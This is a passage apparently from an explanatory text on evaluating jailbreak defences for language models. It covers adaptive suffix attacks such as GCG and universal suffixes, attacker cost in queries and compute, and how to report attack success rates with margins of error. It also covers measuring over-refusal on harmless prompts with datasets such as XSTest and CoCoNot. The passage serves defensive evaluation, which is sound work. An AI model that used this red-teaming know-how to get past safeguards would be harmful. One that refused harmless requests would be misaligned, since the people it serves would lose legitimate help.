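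This reply is strongest for hosted services. Someone who downloads a model can search for a working suffix for as long as they like without anyone noticing, and the developer can't update that copy afterwards. The argument about attackers' effort also weakens if an attack is easy to share, because one person may spend a week finding a universal suffix that everyone else can then use with no effort.

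A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show that a defence makes attacks more expensive, because it doesn't measure what an attack costs. A developer who relies on that argument needs to know how many queries or GPU-hours an attacker uses before the first success, and how long an updated filter lasts before a new attack gets through.

### What a sound test would report

A sound test would use several attacks that work in different ways, and report the attack success rate (ASR) for each, along with the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds. Researchers should also run the attacks on the undefended model, because a faulty attack makes any defence look good. Beyer and colleagues found that one small formatting mistake in GCG lowered its ASR against Llama 2 from 91% to 63%.

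At least one attacker should know how the defence works and search for suffixes that beat the finished system. Researchers should report how much computation and how many replies per request each attack used, and show how the attack success rate changes as these increase. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, the final figure mainly reflects the limits placed on the attacker.

Each rate should come with the number of requests and a margin of error, such as "0 of 40, with an upper limit of 7.2%" instead of "0%". Beyer and colleagues suggest using a small set of requests during development and the full benchmark for the main claims, with no overlap between training and test requests. They also recommend using more than one judge and having people check about 100 replies for each new attack or defence. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report the judge's error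 rates separately for each model and attack.

The harmless prompts should go through the same system as the attacks, with the same weights, chat format, instructions and filter threshold. Otherwise a developer could report the ASR from a strict setting and the compliance rate from a lenient one, a combination no user would get. R2D2's good MMLU score, for example, came from a test that did not use the chat format, where the model refuses most often.

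Over-refusal takes far less computation to measure than robustness, because each harmless prompt needs only one reply and no search. The public dataset CoCoNot has 1,306 harmless prompts similar to XSTest's 250. For a model that answers about 90% of such prompts, using the larger set would reduce the margin of error from about 3.7 percentage points to 1.6.
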